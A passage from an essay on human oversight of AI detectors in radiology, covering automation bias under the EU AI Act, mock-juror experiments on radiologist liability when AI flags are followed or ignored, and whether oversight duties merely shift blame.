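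The two-person rule makes sense for faces, because each person can compare the photographs, but it would be a poor model for flags that people can't check. If two radiologists each confirmed half of our hospital's 109 flags at random, and the hospital acted only on flags that both confirmed, about 27 flags would remain. Still only 8.7% of them would be true, and the hospital would have discarded three quarters of its true detections.

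Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the awareness rule binds providers, although the organisation using the system controls much of what causes automation bias, such as workload and training. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice that the bias exists. They also worry that a provider could comply by urging people to doubt the system, leaving users and the people affected to bear the consequences of wrongly overriding it.

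A notice alone would probably achieve little. Jain's raters saw warnings in several places on the screen and still relied too much on the AI. A notice could achieve even less when a flag can't be checked, because a radiologist who knows they may over-rely on the detector still can't tell which flags are wrong.

### How jurors judge a missed flag

Courts can influence radiologists even without a rule on oversight. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 American adults judged a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

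In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling some participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people who know that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

The order of reading matters too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

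These findings come from people who read short written cases online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's discussion. But the pattern also appears among German adults and physicians. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups thought it less reasonable for a doctor to reject the advice than to accept it.

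That comparison mixes two effects, because the doctor who rejected the AI's advice also departed from standard care. The American raters judged the same treatment less reasonable when it went against the AI's advice. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, but 5.03 when the AI had recommended something else. German physicians' ratings differed less, and that difference could be due to chance.

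If jurors treat tamper flags the same way, radiologists will have a reason to act on all of them. A lawsuit is likely only when a flag was correct and the patient was harmed, so jurors would hear about the correct flag the radiologist ignored but not about the ten or so false flags for each correct one. Telling jurors the detector's predictive value might help. But nobody has tested how jurors respond to tamper flags, and they may be more forgiving when the radiologist couldn't have seen the problem.

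### Shifting blame or forcing better design

Critics argue that oversight duties mostly provide someone to blame. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility without real control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Naito also argues that if the material needing review grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the material must eventually outgrow the capacity, and review becomes nominal. With 30% annual growth and no other increase in capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

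This argument doesn't apply to every flag. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because a hospital can partly manage its caseload. Naito also describes the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The model fits a journal much better, since anyone can submit a paper with doctored figures. The point about control is more relevant to hospitals, where a radiologist who rationally follows every flag changes no outcomes but still signs the report.

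The case for the duties is that they can make companies build systems that people can oversee. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely in practice, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it. On that reading, a company selling a tamper detector couldn't comply just by adding a warning label. It might have to publish error rates, connect each flag to the file's signature and history, and show that staff use this information well. The juror experiments also support publishing error rates, because hospitals that know their detector's error rates can present them in court.

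The evidence so far favors the critics, at least where people can't check the output. The follow-up with mock jurors shows how a procedure can protect a radiologist without making the patient safer, and a hospital could adopt it for that protection alone. The standards that might require more are also late. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

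Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional methods can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove because the right answer is often unknown. A regulator could avoid that problem by giving a hospital's staff a mix of flags it already knows to be true or false, along with the checks they normally have, and seeing whether they act on more of the true flags than the false ones. If they don't, the company and the hospital would have to improve the checks or admit that nobody is overseeing the individual decisions.
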